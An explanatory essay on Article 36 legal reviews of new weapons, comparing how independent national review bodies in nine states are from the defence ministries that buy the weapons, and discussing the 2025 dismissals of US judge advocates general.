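# The independence of weapons-review bodies from the defence departments that buy the weapons

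## What is a weapons review, and what does it mean for a department to certify itself?

A weapons review is a legal check, made before use, of whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law. Lawyers also call it an Article 36 review, after Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. States carry out these reviews themselves, mostly inside their defence ministries. The review body (the person, office or committee that carries out the review) therefore tends to answer to the same minister as the people who want the weapon.

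Whether such a body can refuse a weapon depends on institutional details such as who hires the reviewers, whether their rejection is binding, and who gives them the test data. The same details now affect checks on military artificial intelligence, including autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action.

### The duty and the gap in it

Article 36 covers the "study, development, acquisition or adoption" of a new weapon, means or method of warfare. At these stages, a state party must determine whether using it would, in some or all circumstances, violate the Protocol or any other rule of international law that binds that state.

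The stages cover nearly the whole project before the weapon reaches the troops. Lawand, Coupland and Herby (2006), in *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons, Means and Methods*, take "study" to mean the research phase, "development" to mean building and testing prototypes, and "acquisition" to include buying off the shelf. They wrote the guide for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), and most later writing relies on it. On their reading, a buyer must do its own review rather than rely on the manufacturer's assurances or another state's approval, and a technical modification requires a new review.

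*Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy* (Boulanin, 2015) breaks the legal test into ordered steps. Reviewers first look for a rule that bans or restricts this kind of weapon, such as the treaties on biological weapons and blinding lasers. If they find none, they apply the general rules. The weapon must not be of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, its users must be able to direct it at military targets, and it must not do widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment. If neither treaty nor custom settles the matter, reviewers turn to the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience, under the Martens clause of 1899. Reviewers apply only the law that binds their own state, so a state that has joined the 1997 Ottawa Convention must reject an anti-personnel mine that a state outside it might approve.

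The words "in some or all circumstances" matter because, while poison is always unlawful, many weapons are lawful in some uses and unlawful in others. A review therefore often ends in approval with conditions. The ICRC limits the inquiry to a weapon's normal or expected use, because soldiers can misuse almost anything. That limit is sensible, but it gives considerable influence to whoever writes down what the normal use will be. This is usually the procuring department, the defence ministry or military service that develops or buys the weapon.

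Article 36 contains no rule on who must do the review. In its 1987 commentary on the Protocol, the ICRC inferred a duty to set up internal procedures, which other parties may ask about. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, reads the article as leaving the rest open, so the reviewer could be a standing committee, a single ministry official, or even a commander in the field with a legal adviser at hand, provided the reviewer knows enough international law. Dienelt (2018), in *The Shadowy Existence of the Weapons Review and Its Impact on Disarmament*, adds that the duty is one of conduct, not of result, meaning that the state must determine whether a weapon is lawful, but Article 36 prescribes no particular consequence if it finds the weapon unlawful. Using an unlawful weapon would still break other rules. The state does not have to publish its findings.

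### What the drafters turned down

Dienelt recounts that six Western states proposed a provision similar to Article 36 at a preparatory conference in 1972, and that some delegations wanted to go further in the later debates, which produced plans for a special international body on weapons and for an independent institution to gather facts about them. Opponents objected that such plans implied disarmament, which was outside the conference's mandate.

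The most developed plan was draft Article 86 bis. It would have created a committee of 31 states, elected for three years with an equitable geographical spread, which could recommend by majority vote that states ban or restrict particular conventional weapons. The Swiss Federal Political Department's *Official Records of the Diplomatic Conference* (1978) contain the speech that Mexico's delegate, de Icaza, gave to introduce it on 31 May 1977. He argued that civilians had made up half the victims of the Second World War and some 80 per cent in Korea and Vietnam, so the law protecting civilians could no longer leave out weapons. He also said that the committee would not in itself place any obligation on the parties. The adopted Protocol has no such committee. The conference instead recommended separate talks on specific weapons, which led to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons of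 1980.

This was not a defeat for independent weapons review, because the 31 states would have recommended new rules for whole categories of weapon rather than examining a government's procurement files and ruling on a particular missile. The draft also had no bearing on how independent a national reviewer should be from the ministry.

A closer precedent is the idea of a central agency that would have conducted the reviews itself. McClelland (2003), then a serving British Army lawyer who reviewed land weapons, gives two reasons against it in *The review of weapons in accordance with Article 36*: states would never give secret performance data to an international agency, and a uniform procedure would fit badly with purchasing systems that differ from country to country. The secrecy argument is convincing against an international reviewer, but it has little force against a national one outside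 the defence ministry whose staff hold security clearances. The argument about fit applies better to a national body, because an outside reviewer may well hear about projects later than an inside one, and legal advice that arrives after the key purchasing decisions changes very little.

The ICRC's guide also leaves the form of the review body open. Lawand and colleagues accept a body that the defence ministry sets up and holds to account, and they see an advantage in this, since the same ministry issues the instructions for handling weapons. They mention a body spanning several departments as an alternative. Whatever its form, they want the body to be able to work in an "impartial manner", based on law and relevant expertise. They are firmer about what should follow from a review, and find it difficult to justify buying a weapon without a favourable determination. They would also let reviewers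 demand further information and order tests. Given how much depends on the reviewers' impartiality, it is odd that the guide has no heading on how they are appointed or removed.

The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict* (2019) reported that the ICRC was updating the guide, but Buchan, writing in 2026, still cites the 2006 text.

### Who actually does it

More than 170 states are party to the Protocol, but fewer than 20 countries have a known review practice. The second figure is the best available, but it dates from a 2019 article in The Strategist, and Buchan repeats it without a new count. It may also miss states that don't publicise their reviews. France and the United Kingdom, for example, had told the ICRC by 2006 that they carried out reviews under ministry instructions, which they had not released. Even fewer states have given detailed accounts. Six had given the ICRC their procedures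 when the guide appeared, and Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017), in *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews*, describe nine, using governments' answers to a questionnaire. Any comparison of review bodies therefore relies on a small group of states that were willing to describe their own reviews.

The United States never joined the Protocol and so is not bound by Article 36, but its Department of Defense has required legal reviews since an instruction of 16 October 1974, more than two years before the Protocol existed. The instruction assigned each review to the judge advocate general, the senior uniformed lawyer, of the service acquiring the weapon, and required it to be completed before the first production contract. Sweden also set up its own review mechanism in 1974.

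The United States treats these reviews as policy. Buchan quotes its position that Article 36 does not reflect customary law, the unwritten law that binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. Israel, which is also outside the Protocol, reviews its weapons but does not call the article a customary duty either. Lawand and colleagues think the requirement arguably applies to every state, because a government that may not use illegal weapons has to find out which ones are illegal. The disagreement matters in practice because a department that binds itself by its own instruction can also rewrite that instruction.

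### One shell, from requirement to fielding

Suppose an army wants a new artillery shell. This example is invented, but its stages follow McClelland's outline of how armed forces buy equipment, and its division of labour follows Lawand and colleagues' description of the US Army's 1979 regulation.

The gunners want the shell because their present ammunition does not reach far enough, a shortfall known as a capability gap. The army turns the request into a concept, and the defence department pays for it from its procurement budget. The project manager who takes charge will probably move to another post within two or three years. A lawyer could already be useful at this stage. International law forbids weapons that injure mainly by fragments X-rays cannot detect, for instance, and it costs least to discover such a problem while the weapon is still a concept.

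Next the department refines the design and tests it. Analysts use computer scenarios to see how much the shell adds on the battlefield, and then crews fire prototypes. If a company already sells something suitable, the company supplies data, and McClelland warns that it will dwell on the good points. Under the 1979 regulation, the Army's "materiel developer", the organisation responsible for developing the weapon, had to give the judge advocate general any further information that officer requested. The developer also had to run experiments itself at the judge advocate general's request, including studies of the wounds a projectile makes. The Surgeon General provided medical advice.

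After receiving the results, the judge advocate general's office asks how far from the aim point the shell lands, how often it fails to explode, whether its components are toxic, and what injuries it causes for what military gain. The office also needs the concept of use, which describes how commanders will use the shell. The judge advocate general then signs a legal opinion. The department awards the production contract, tests production batches and issues the shell to its units. If the law or the shell later changes, the lawyers review the shell again.

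The department certifies itself with that signature. Self-certification is a department's own finding, made by people who answer to it, that its weapon meets the law or its policy. The gunners, the project manager, the testers and the lawyer all work for the same department, and in this example nobody outside it has to agree before the shell goes into service. The department also certifies itself in smaller ways earlier, when it writes the description of normal use against which its lawyer judges the shell and produces most of the evidence.

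The opinion may still be right. McClelland points out that military and humanitarian aims largely coincide on accuracy, because an army gains nothing from an expensive shell that misses. They coincide less on suffering, since a shell that wounds more severely than it needs to may still look like a good purchase to the people who asked for it. A legal defect found after years of spending is also far more awkward than one found at the design stage. A reviewer's position matters most in cases like these, when an honest opinion would cost the department money.

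### What independence consists of

Four features of a review body bear on whether it can give that answer.

- Housing is the body's place in government: inside the service that buys the weapon, elsewhere in the defence ministry, or outside the ministry altogether.
- Appointment and dismissal covers who picks the reviewers, how long they serve, who can remove or reassign them, and who decides on their next promotion.
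- Power and appeal concerns what follows a negative finding. The department may lawfully set aside an advisory decision, whereas a binding decision stops the weapon unless a named authority reverses it. An appeal route is a set path by which someone can ask a higher authority to reconsider.
- Information is what the reviewers get to see and from whom, including whether anyone must tell them about a new project and whether they can order tests or have to work from the project's own file.

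These do not always go together. A committee outside the ministry may depend entirely on the ministry's data, and a military lawyer inside the ministry may hold what McClelland calls an effective veto.

Formal independence is separation from the department that is written into the rules on where a review body sits, how its reviewers are appointed and dismissed, its budget and its powers. Actual independence is the extent to which reviewers reach findings their department dislikes and stand by them. Anyone with access to the rules can assess formal independence, but assessing actual independence requires evidence of how reviewers behave, which is harder to get because reviews often stay classified or restricted.

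The existing evidence can be hard to interpret. Belgium's chief of defence may lawfully ignore the review commission's advice, but Boulanin and Verbruggen report that the commission's findings usually prevail. This could mean that the reviewers have real influence, or that they seldom write anything the chief would want to ignore. Counting refusals does not settle the question either. Dutch reviewers tell the requesting party early when a negative decision is coming so that it can withdraw the request, and a weapon they have in effect stopped may then never be recorded as a refusal.

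## Where do states house their weapons reviewers?

Outsiders can usually find out where weapons reviewers work, though they seldom see how the reviewers behave. Nine states described their review bodies to Boulanin and Verbruggen in 2017. In eight of them, everyone with a regular part in the review worked for the defence ministry, the armed forces or a defence agency. The ninth, Sweden, also draws on its foreign ministry and is the only one that calls its review body independent of the government.

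Reviewers can be close to the buyer because of who employs them or because of who must agree to their opinions. A US Army lawyer who reviews an Army missile works for the service that wants it, but doesn't need the agreement of the people buying it. The Dutch director of legal affairs works for the ministry rather than a single service, but must agree every opinion with the head of the organisation that buys the equipment. It is unclear which lawyer is freer to object.

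The table lists first the committees on which the purchasing side has a seat, and Sweden last. Its entries describe the situation in 2017, except for the British entry (2016) and the membership of the Swedish body (2021).

| State | Review body and its home | Who takes part | Founding rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Advisory Commission on International Law and Conventional Weapons Use, in the defence ministry | Chief of Defence (chair); directors of legal affairs, policy, materiel and medical care; chair of the working group | Ministerial decision of 1978, renewed in 2007 and 2014 |
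| Norway | Chief of Defence International Law Committee, under the Chief of Defence | Ministry's law section (chair); joint headquarters, staff college, logistics organisation, research institute | Ministry directive of 2003 |
| Germany | Steering Group, under the ministry's legal directorate | Legal branch (lead); directorates for equipment, planning, security policy, forces policy, and strategy and operations | Joint service regulation of 2016 |
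| Belgium | Commission for the Legal Review of New Weapons, reporting to the Chief of Defence | Six permanent members from the ministry; the programme's own experts join for each weapon | General order of the Chief of Defence, 2002 |
| Switzerland | Law of Armed Conflict Section, in the defence ministry | The section's lawyers; specialists on request | Ministry ordinance and a directive at Chief of Defence level, since 2007 |
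| New Zealand | Director of Defence Legal Services, in the Defence Force | The Director; weapons specialists and civilian experts as needed | Defence Force Order under the Defence Act 1990 |
| United Kingdom | Legal branch of the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre | One lawyer each from the navy, army and air force | Formal system since 1998 |
| United States | No single body; lawyers in each service or agency that acquires weapons | That service's or agency's authorised attorneys | Defence Department directive and each service's regulation |
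| Sweden | Delegation for International Law Monitoring of Arms Projects, an authority under the defence ministry | Up to eight members from two ministries, the armed forces, and the materiel and research agencies | Government Ordinance 2007:936 |

As the last column shows, most of the other states share the American weakness: the department can rewrite its own rules. In seven of the nine, the working rules come from the defence minister, the ministry or the military chief. New Zealand's review is based on two Acts of Parliament, but the Chief of Defence Force assigned it to the Director. The German regulation binds everyone in the ministry and the armed forces, but it ranks as something like a military order, not a law. Only the Swedish body is clearly based on a rule that the government as a whole issued.

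### Committees on which the buyer sits

The Dutch defence minister set up the Advisory Commission in 1978. A later ministerial decision, published in the government gazette (Staatscourant, 2008), made the Chief of Defence, the country's most senior officer, its chair. The minister issued a new decision in June 2014 to match a reorganised ministry, and the Chief of Defence was still chair in 2017.

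If the Dutch navy wants a new type of ammunition, it sends a request to the commission's secretary, and a working group chaired by the Deputy Director of Legal Affairs investigates. The 2014 decision (Staatscourant, 2014) also gives one seat each in the group to the army, the navy, the air force, the military police, the materiel organisation, the medical organisation, the policy directorate and two branches of the defence staff. The navy therefore helps to examine its own request. The chair takes the group's draft opinion to the commission, whose six members include the director of the materiel organisation, and the minister makes the final decision.

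Boulanin and Verbruggen report that the working group and the commission both decide by consensus. The materiel director can therefore hold up a refusal, but the director of legal affairs can also hold up an approval, so the rule doesn't simply favour the buyer. It favours a decision that everyone can accept, which will often be an approval with conditions, and the Dutch have approved very few weapons without conditions. This is weak evidence of pressure, because most weapons have some unlawful use and a fully independent reviewer would attach conditions too.

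There is a decent argument for having the Chief of Defence chair the review body. The chief issues directives that put many of the restrictions into practice, and an officer who has already agreed to a restriction is less likely to neglect it. But the chief also has to equip the forces, and the body's most senior lawyer is only the deputy chair. The membership may also affect what is discussed. The Dutch process weighs general policy and possible bad publicity along with the law, which is unsurprising given that the policy director is a member. A weapon could then be rejected because it would look bad, or approved because the government badly wants it, and a later reader of the opinion might struggle to separate the legal finding from the other considerations.

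Norway set up its first review committee in 1994, replaced it in 1998 and replaced it again in 2003 during a reorganisation of the armed forces. The military organisation headed by the Chief of Defence still carries out ordinary legal assessments, and the present committee helps with particularly difficult matters. Routine reviews therefore take place closer to the buyer than the committee's membership would suggest.

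A law section of the defence ministry leads the committee and acts as its secretariat. The other members come from the joint headquarters, the staff college, the defence research institute and the Defence Logistics Organisation, which is the member closest to purchasing. Equipment bodies may once have had more influence. *Proposals Regarding a Weapons Review Process in South Africa (Part 2)* (Moorhouse and Abrahams, 2011) lists both the Army Materiel Command and the logistics organisation as members under the 2003 directive. The command was no longer listed in 2017, but this could reflect a merger of offices rather than a decision to reduce the buyers' influence.

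The committee is subordinate to the Chief of Defence, and the ministry's lawyers lead it on the Chief's behalf. Working for the ministry should give the lawyers a little independence from the Chief, but it gives them none from the ministry, which must approve the larger acquisitions submitted to it. The committee must meet at least twice a year and report annually to the Chief of Defence, who also heads the organisation that wants the weapons.

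In Germany, the lawyers have more control. The defence ministry set up its Steering Group in March 2015, and the 2016 regulation set out the procedure. The International and Operational Law Branch of the legal directorate is responsible for the group. The other directorates, including the one for equipment, send representatives who serve mainly as points of contact. These representatives find technical or military specialists for the lawyers and may propose projects for review. A directorate may send different representatives for different weapons.

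The German equipment directorate contributes knowledge to a process that the lawyers run, whereas the Dutch materiel director must agree to the result. The German ministry also hopes that the representatives will take an awareness of the legal criteria back to their own directorates. If this works, engineers will drop some doubtful designs before anyone asks for a review, and including the buyer will have made the law more effective. This would be very difficult to observe from outside, because the lawyers would never write an opinion on those designs.

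Belgium's weapons-review commission has no permanent member from the purchasing side, but that side joins it for each weapon under review. The Chief of Defence created the commission in 2002, and all six permanent members come from the defence ministry. A legal adviser chairs it, and the secretary, who drafts the advice, comes from the same legal department. The other four are a military doctor and three advisers, one each on the law of armed conflict, weapons treaties, and research and technology. The commission may also consult academics or the department of the Royal Military Academy that tests ammunition.

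The experts responsible for developing or acquiring the weapon then join them. They probably know the weapon better than anyone else present, and they may have spent years on it. Boulanin and Verbruggen describe them as involved in the review but do not say whether they vote. The commission usually needs unanimity, so if these experts do vote, a single one of them could prevent a unanimous refusal.

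The Belgian procedure partly remedies this. When the members can't agree, the advice sets out their different opinions, and the director general of the legal department adds a personal view before sending the file to the Chief of Defence, who makes the decision. In the Netherlands, a lawyer's objection may go unrecorded if the lawyer gives way for the sake of consensus.

When the commission has no time to meet, legal advisers may assess a weapon without it, for example if Belgian troops abroad urgently need to use another country's ammunition. Any protection that comes from having six people involved is then lost, probably in the same cases where commanders press hardest for approval.

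### Legal offices without a committee

Switzerland and New Zealand give the review to a legal office. The buyer has no seat because there is no committee to sit on.

Switzerland did not review weapons systematically before 2007. Since then the Law of Armed Conflict Section of the defence ministry has carried out the reviews, consulting chemists, doctors or physicists when needed. It starts when project planners draft the system's specifications, and it can review the weapon again after the department has chosen a model. The problem with starting early is that the lawyers later judge a weapon whose specifications they have already accepted, and rejecting it would require them to correct their own advice. Giving the second review to a lawyer who had no part in the first would avoid this, though a small section may not have one to spare.

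New Zealand's Director of Defence Legal Services consults more widely. Military and civilian specialists take part, some from outside the government or the country, and the lawyers may include some from the Crown Law Office, which is not part of the Defence Force. Commercial weapons suppliers also provide support. The choice of experts depends on the weapon, so outsiders are not guaranteed a place. The Director's authority to review comes from the commander of the force that will use the weapon. Judged only by where the reviewer is housed, this is one of the least independent of the nine arrangements, but the Director's refusal binds the Defence Force.

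Britain has moved its reviewers away from the weapons' buyers. When it ratified the Protocol in 1998, it set up a formal review system inside the Ministry of Defence. It later moved the work to the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre at Shrivenham, which Boulanin and Verbruggen call a satellite office. The ministry's *UK Weapon Reviews* describes the centre in 2016 as the ministry's think tank, which writes military doctrine and studies how the forces might fight in future. Its legal branch had one serving lawyer from each of the three services, all qualified barristers or solicitors with current practising certificates. Postings normally lasted three years, and the senior post rotated among the services.

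The ministry called the centre "completely independent" of the chains of command of the navy, army and air force. This separates the lawyers from the service that will fire the weapon but not from the ministry, because they write their reviews on behalf of its central legal services, and the centre itself belonged to Joint Forces Command. A naval lawyer on a three-year posting may also expect to return to the navy, perhaps soon after reviewing a torpedo it wanted. Having lawyers from all three services in one small office reduces the risk of bias, since a colleague from another service can lead or check the review. By 2016, two lawyers had to sign every review.

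The move to a doctrine centre has another advantage, which the ministry doesn't mention. Reviewers usually have to rely on the buyer to tell them how a weapon will normally be used. At Shrivenham the lawyers work alongside the people who write doctrine, so they can ask them too.

The UK's reviewing lawyers work more closely with procurement teams than an organisation chart would show. The Ministry of Defence describes them as in constant contact with those teams, and a lawyer who has finished a draft sends it to the team to confirm that the technical description is correct and complete. This check is sensible, because a legal opinion based on the wrong failure rate is unreliable. But it also gives the buyer a chance to influence the opinion before it is final. If the team persuades the lawyer that fewer munitions will fail to explode than the draft assumed, the legal conclusion may change.

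All this describes Britain before its defence reorganisation of 2025, which may have changed the lawyers' place in the chain of command.

In the United States, the reviewing lawyers work inside the services that buy the weapons. Defence Department policy requires an authorised attorney to review each weapon the department intends to acquire, but it sets up no central office and prescribes no single procedure. The secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force must each ensure that the reviews happen, and in 2017 each service followed its own regulation. A reviewing lawyer therefore normally answers to the same service secretary as the people seeking to acquire the weapon.

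Two American practices partly make up for this. The department's attorneys often show their reviews to lawyers in its other legal offices and ask whether they agree. And if a second service decides to buy the same weapon, it must obtain its own review, even if its lawyers have already endorsed the first. A missile that both the Navy and the Air Force buy is therefore reviewed by lawyers with different superiors, though the second review is less independent if its writer has already approved the first. A weapon that only one service wants may get no outside opinion, because policy does not require lawyers to consult the other offices.

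### Sweden's Delegation

Sweden's government created its review body, the Delegation, as a standing committee in 1974, before the Protocol existed. In 1994 it turned the Delegation into a board authority, a small public agency of its own. Ordinance 2007:936 now governs the Delegation's membership and work. According to *Ett effektivt förbud mot dödliga autonoma vapensystem* ("An effective ban on lethal autonomous weapon systems", 2021), by a Swedish working group on autonomous weapons, the Delegation may have up to eight members. The government appoints all of them and the secretary for a fixed period, and chooses the chair and vice-chair.

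The Government of Sweden's *Delegation for International Humanitarian Law Monitoring of Arms Projects* gives the Delegation responsibility for the weapons projects of Swedish government agencies generally, including the police and the coast guard as well as the armed forces. It completes about two or three reviews a year. Its annual report goes to the government, whereas the Norwegian committee's goes to the Chief of Defence, so the Swedish reviewers have readers other than the people who asked for the weapons.

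In Geneva in November 2007, the Swedish delegate, Tornberg, answered a request from the ICRC for information about national review mechanisms. According to the United Nations' *Summary record of the 3rd meeting* (2009), Tornberg called Sweden's review body, the Delegation, independent and said the constitution prevents the government from influencing its decisions, although an authority that dislikes a decision may appeal to the government. Tornberg added that Sweden thinks any review mechanism should be independent and have the authority to undertake reviews. The public should have access to its decisions and be able to ask it to start a review, and the armed forces should have to notify it of every planned acquisition.

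Although the Delegation is an authority under the defence ministry, the constitution protects its individual decisions. A Swedish defence minister therefore couldn't instruct it to approve a missile. Nothing comparable appears in the published descriptions for the other eight states, and a reviewer there who resisted such an instruction would have to rely on professional duty or a superior's support.

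The members' other jobs raise doubts about the Delegation's independence. In 2021 they worked for the defence ministry, the foreign ministry, the armed forces, the Defence Materiel Administration and the Defence Research Agency. The materiel administration buys weapons, the research agency works on weapons technology, and the armed forces use the results. Under the ordinance, all three are among the agencies that must report their projects to the Delegation. Boulanin and Verbruggen add that the arms technology experts come from the materiel and research agencies, so the Delegation's in-house technical expertise comes from organisations it reviews.

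The constitution protects the Delegation from the government, but it can't protect members from pressure in their regular jobs. The Delegation conducts only two or three reviews a year, so members also have other jobs. An engineer from the materiel administration who votes against one of its missiles goes back to work there afterwards, where they may see the missile's project team, and can feel pressure without anyone making a threat.

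The engineer, however, may never have worked on the missile in question. According to the working group's report, the Swedish members take part as experts, because of their own knowledge of law, technology, medicine or the use of weapons. The government appoints them for a set period. The Dutch materiel director, by contrast, sits on the commission because of that job and can hardly set aside the role of buyer during meetings. The Swedish members come from five employers. No single agency controls a majority of those employers, and one of them, the foreign ministry, does not buy weapons. None of the other eight bodies gives a regular seat to a ministry other than defence.

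Sweden would also have difficulty finding replacements. In a country of its size, many of the people who understand how a modern missile works have presumably worked for the materiel agency, the research agency or the manufacturer. Excluding them all might make the Delegation very independent but unable to follow the technical evidence. A milder rule would have members stand aside when their own agency's project comes up, but with only eight members, this could remove the only one who understands a key component, such as the fuse. The Delegation could also consult such experts without giving them a say in the decision, much as German lawyers consult the equipment directorate's representatives.

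Sweden's reviewers are formally the best protected of the nine against a minister or a military chief, but they are much less protected against the purchasing agencies. The evidence for both judgements comes largely from Swedish officials. Tornberg was speaking for the government, Boulanin and Verbruggen relied on the authorities' answers, and the passage on the Delegation in *Ett effektivt förbud mot dödliga autonoma vapensystem* is by someone named Andersson, probably the Mikael Andersson whom the Government of Sweden lists as the Delegation's secretary. These officials are well placed to know the rules, but less likely to volunteer that a member gave in to pressure.

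### Does a committee make reviewers independent?

Moorhouse and Abrahams recommend that South Africa carry out its duty under Article 36 through a standing committee with permanent and temporary members. They believe this would best secure an independent and impartial review and so make the process legitimate. They compare three structures: a committee can conduct the review itself; a single official, such as the chief of the armed forces, can decide on the advice of a standing committee; or a single official, such as the head of the defence legal services, can decide after consulting experts, as in the United States and Australia.

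The arguments for using a committee rather than a single official mostly concern competence and speed, not independence. McClelland notes that a committee guarantees that the right experts are present, and that a single official with many weapons to review can cause delays. Both points are sound, but a panel of excellent engineers can still be entirely dependent on the department that buys the weapons.

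Moorhouse and Abrahams propose a standing committee of permanent and temporary experts, but their list of possible members would allow either a committee with hardly anyone from the defence department or one made up of buyers and manufacturers with one military lawyer. Members could come from the departments of health, foreign affairs and environmental affairs, from universities and from private legal practice. They could also come from the defence department's Acquisition and Procurement Division, Logistics Division and Matériel Board, and from parts of the arms industry. Weapons designers and medical experts would have permanent seats, while specialists in fields such as eye medicine or lasers would join when their expertise was needed.

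A better argument for committees than the one they give is that a minister or general who wants a particular answer would find it harder to pressure eight people than one lawyer, and the attempt would be more likely to become known. This only holds if the eight have different superiors. A committee whose members share a superior adds expertise, and perhaps some witnesses, but not much protection. The six members of the Dutch commission all work within one ministry, whereas the Swedish members have five employers.

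A single legal officer is more accountable than a committee because everyone knows whose opinion it is. British reviewers sign their advice and hold practising certificates, so a dishonest review would put their professional standing at risk. In a committee that works by consensus, responsibility for a bad opinion is spread so widely that nobody may feel it. But a single officer is also easier to isolate, so the officer's independence depends heavily on who controls their next posting.

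Boulanin cites W. Hays Parks, a senior lawyer for the US Army, who thought it mattered more for a state to have a working review programme than to choose any particular form for it. Parks is surely right about the many states that have no known review, where even one conscientious lawyer in the ministry would be a great improvement. His point is less helpful to a state that already has a programme and wants to know whether its reviewers could refuse a weapon that the minister, the army and the manufacturer all want. The easiest change for such a state would probably be to keep the buyer's experts in the room to answer questions, then ask them to leave before the reviewers decide.

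## Who appoints the reviewers, and who can dismiss them?

A reviewer may hesitate to refuse a weapon if someone who wants it controls the reviewer's job, even after the buyer's experts leave the room. States publish a fair amount about how people join a review body but very little about how they leave it. Boulanin and Verbruggen describe the membership of the bodies in Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Sweden, but record no grounds for dismissal for any of them. Ordinary employment law or military law presumably governs dismissal, which would make reviewers about as secure in that role as in whatever other job they hold.

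### How reviewers get the job

Most reviewers have the role because they hold another office. This is true of every member of the Dutch commission, and membership lasts as long as the main job. A minister who replaces the director of legal affairs therefore also replaces the commission's deputy chair, and needs no reason connected with weapons. The arrangement also gives members some protection, because a minister can't remove the medical director from the commission over one unwelcome opinion without also finding a new medical director.

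Reviewers have less protection where an institution only sends a representative, as several do in Norway and Germany. A German directorate that finds its representative too strict can send someone else next time without having to dismiss anyone.

New Zealand's Chief of Defence Force assigned the reviews to the Director of Defence Legal Services, and could presumably give them to someone else without dismissing the Director.

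In Belgium, the director general of the defence ministry's legal department appoints a legal adviser to chair the weapons-review commission, and the head of the medical service appoints its doctor. A chair who disagrees with the director general about a weapon is therefore disagreeing with the person who appointed them. The risk to the chair's independence is smaller because the director general does not buy the weapon.

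Members of Sweden's Delegation serve fixed terms, which protect them only if the government can't end those terms early. Boulanin and Verbruggen record no rule on early dismissal. A fixed term also doesn't protect a member who hopes to be reappointed if the same government makes that decision.

The United States has the most elaborate rules, at least for the judge advocates general who head the services' legal corps. They seldom write weapons reviews, but many of the lawyers who write them belong to their corps. Since 2025 the United States has also provided the best evidence of how such protections work when a defence secretary wants different lawyers.

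### The US judge advocates general

Congress.wiki's *Judge Advocate General, Deputy Judge Advocate General, and general officers* gives the text of section 7037 of title 10 of the US Code, under which the President appoints the Army's judge advocate general for a four-year term with the Senate's consent. The President chooses from Army lawyers whom the Secretary of the Army recommends. Candidates must belong to the bar and have at least eight years' experience of legal duties as commissioned officers. A board of officers must also recommend the candidate, and the official version on GovInfo makes that board subject to the procedures for ordinary promotion boards "insofar as practicable".

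The section also forbids any officer or employee of the Defence Department to interfere with the judge advocate general's ability to give independent legal advice to the Secretary of the Army or the Army's Chief of Staff. It gives the same protection to judge advocates in military units who advise commanders. PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §9037* shows that the Air Force's law sets the same term and also requires Senate consent. Duke University's *Is independent, nonpartisan legal advice from military lawyers on the chopping block?* (2025) quotes the Air Force's ban on interference and notes similar provisions for the Army and the Navy.

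The ban is strongly worded, but it fits weapons reviews awkwardly. It protects advice to a service's leaders and to unit commanders. A weapons review may instead go to the office developing a missile, and it is unclear whether the ban covers the lawyer who writes it. The ban also binds only people in the Defence Department, which excludes the President. The section sets a four-year term but lists no grounds for ending it early.

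On 21 February 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was requesting nominations for all three judge advocate general posts. He seems to have dismissed two officers, although many accounts say three. According to The Journal, he fired Lieutenant General Joseph Berger of the Army and Lieutenant General Charles Plummer of the Air Force, while the Navy's Vice Admiral Christopher French had retired about two months earlier. *'People Are Very Scared'* (2025) adds that Rear Admiral Lia Reynolds, who was already doing French's job, stayed in place for the time being.

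The department gave no reason relating to either man's conduct. Hegseth gave a general reason on Fox News that Sunday, saying he wanted lawyers who give "sound constitutional advice" and don't try to be roadblocks, Law & Crime reported. On Monday he told reporters he did not want "roadblocks to orders that are given by a commander in chief".

There had been friction before this. ABC17 News reported that Berger's office had tried to discuss the legal basis of a mass purge it expected to have to defend in court, and that an official named Young would speak only to the Army's top civilian lawyer. On 14 February a social media account that Hegseth often engaged with accused Berger of defying his policies against diversity programmes, which the Army denied. Hegseth fired Berger a week later. Any of this could have contributed to the firing, and none of it concerned a weapon. But the stated reason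 may matter more to a weapons reviewer than the real one, because a lawyer who refuses to approve a missile is a roadblock in Hegseth's sense.

Senator Hirono and her co-signatories argued in a letter to Hegseth that the dismissals appeared to directly violate the ban on interference. Some former military lawyers were less concerned. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Will TJAG Firings Diminish the Import of Military Legal Advice?* quotes Charles Dunlap, a former deputy judge advocate general of the Air Force, who thought the administration had a right to leaders who would carry out its policies, so long as the policies were legal. Thomas Ayres, a former general counsel of the Air Force, wrote that Hegseth could ask for new nominations. But Steven Lepper, another retired Air Force lawyer, took the "roadblocks" remark to imply that legal oversight was expendable.

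The disagreement depends on what counts as interference. If it means only telling a lawyer what to write or blocking a memo, replacing the lawyer doesn't count. But removing someone because of the advice they are likely to give affects that advice more than any edit could, and it affects the successor's advice too. Hirono's reading seems closer to the purpose of the ban. But it would also turn a four-year term into something like tenure, which Congress could have written into the law if it wanted to. The courts may never settle the point, because the department's departures from its legal culture are beyond judicial review, according to Executive Functions' *The Decaying Legal Culture in the Defense Department*.

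### The successors

Hegseth also changed how the department chose the next judge advocates general. He said the usual vetting by military lawyers perpetuated the status quo. Executive Functions describes a process that reduced those lawyers' role and strengthened his own.

The new Army judge advocate general, Bobby Christine, was a National Guard general and a district attorney in Georgia. President Trump nominated him on 19 June 2025 and he took office on 1 July, according to NAFUSA's *Bobby Christine Named U.S. Judge Advocate General* (2025). The Navy post went to David Bligh, whom Military Times (2025) described as the first Marine to hold it in more than a century. The Air Force post was still vacant in December 2025, and the deputy who had stood in for Plummer had stepped away in October. It later went to Christopher Eason, who, like Christine, came from the reserves rather than from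 a career as an active-duty military lawyer.

A lawyer with an unusual background isn't necessarily compliant, and a reservist with a civilian practice may even have less to lose by objecting. The Senate's handling of the nominations weakened the safeguard. It confirmed all three men by voice vote without hearings, and Executive Functions found no public sign that any member of the Armed Services Committee had asked why the vetting had changed. Requiring legislative consent gives legislators a chance to ask such questions but doesn't oblige them to.

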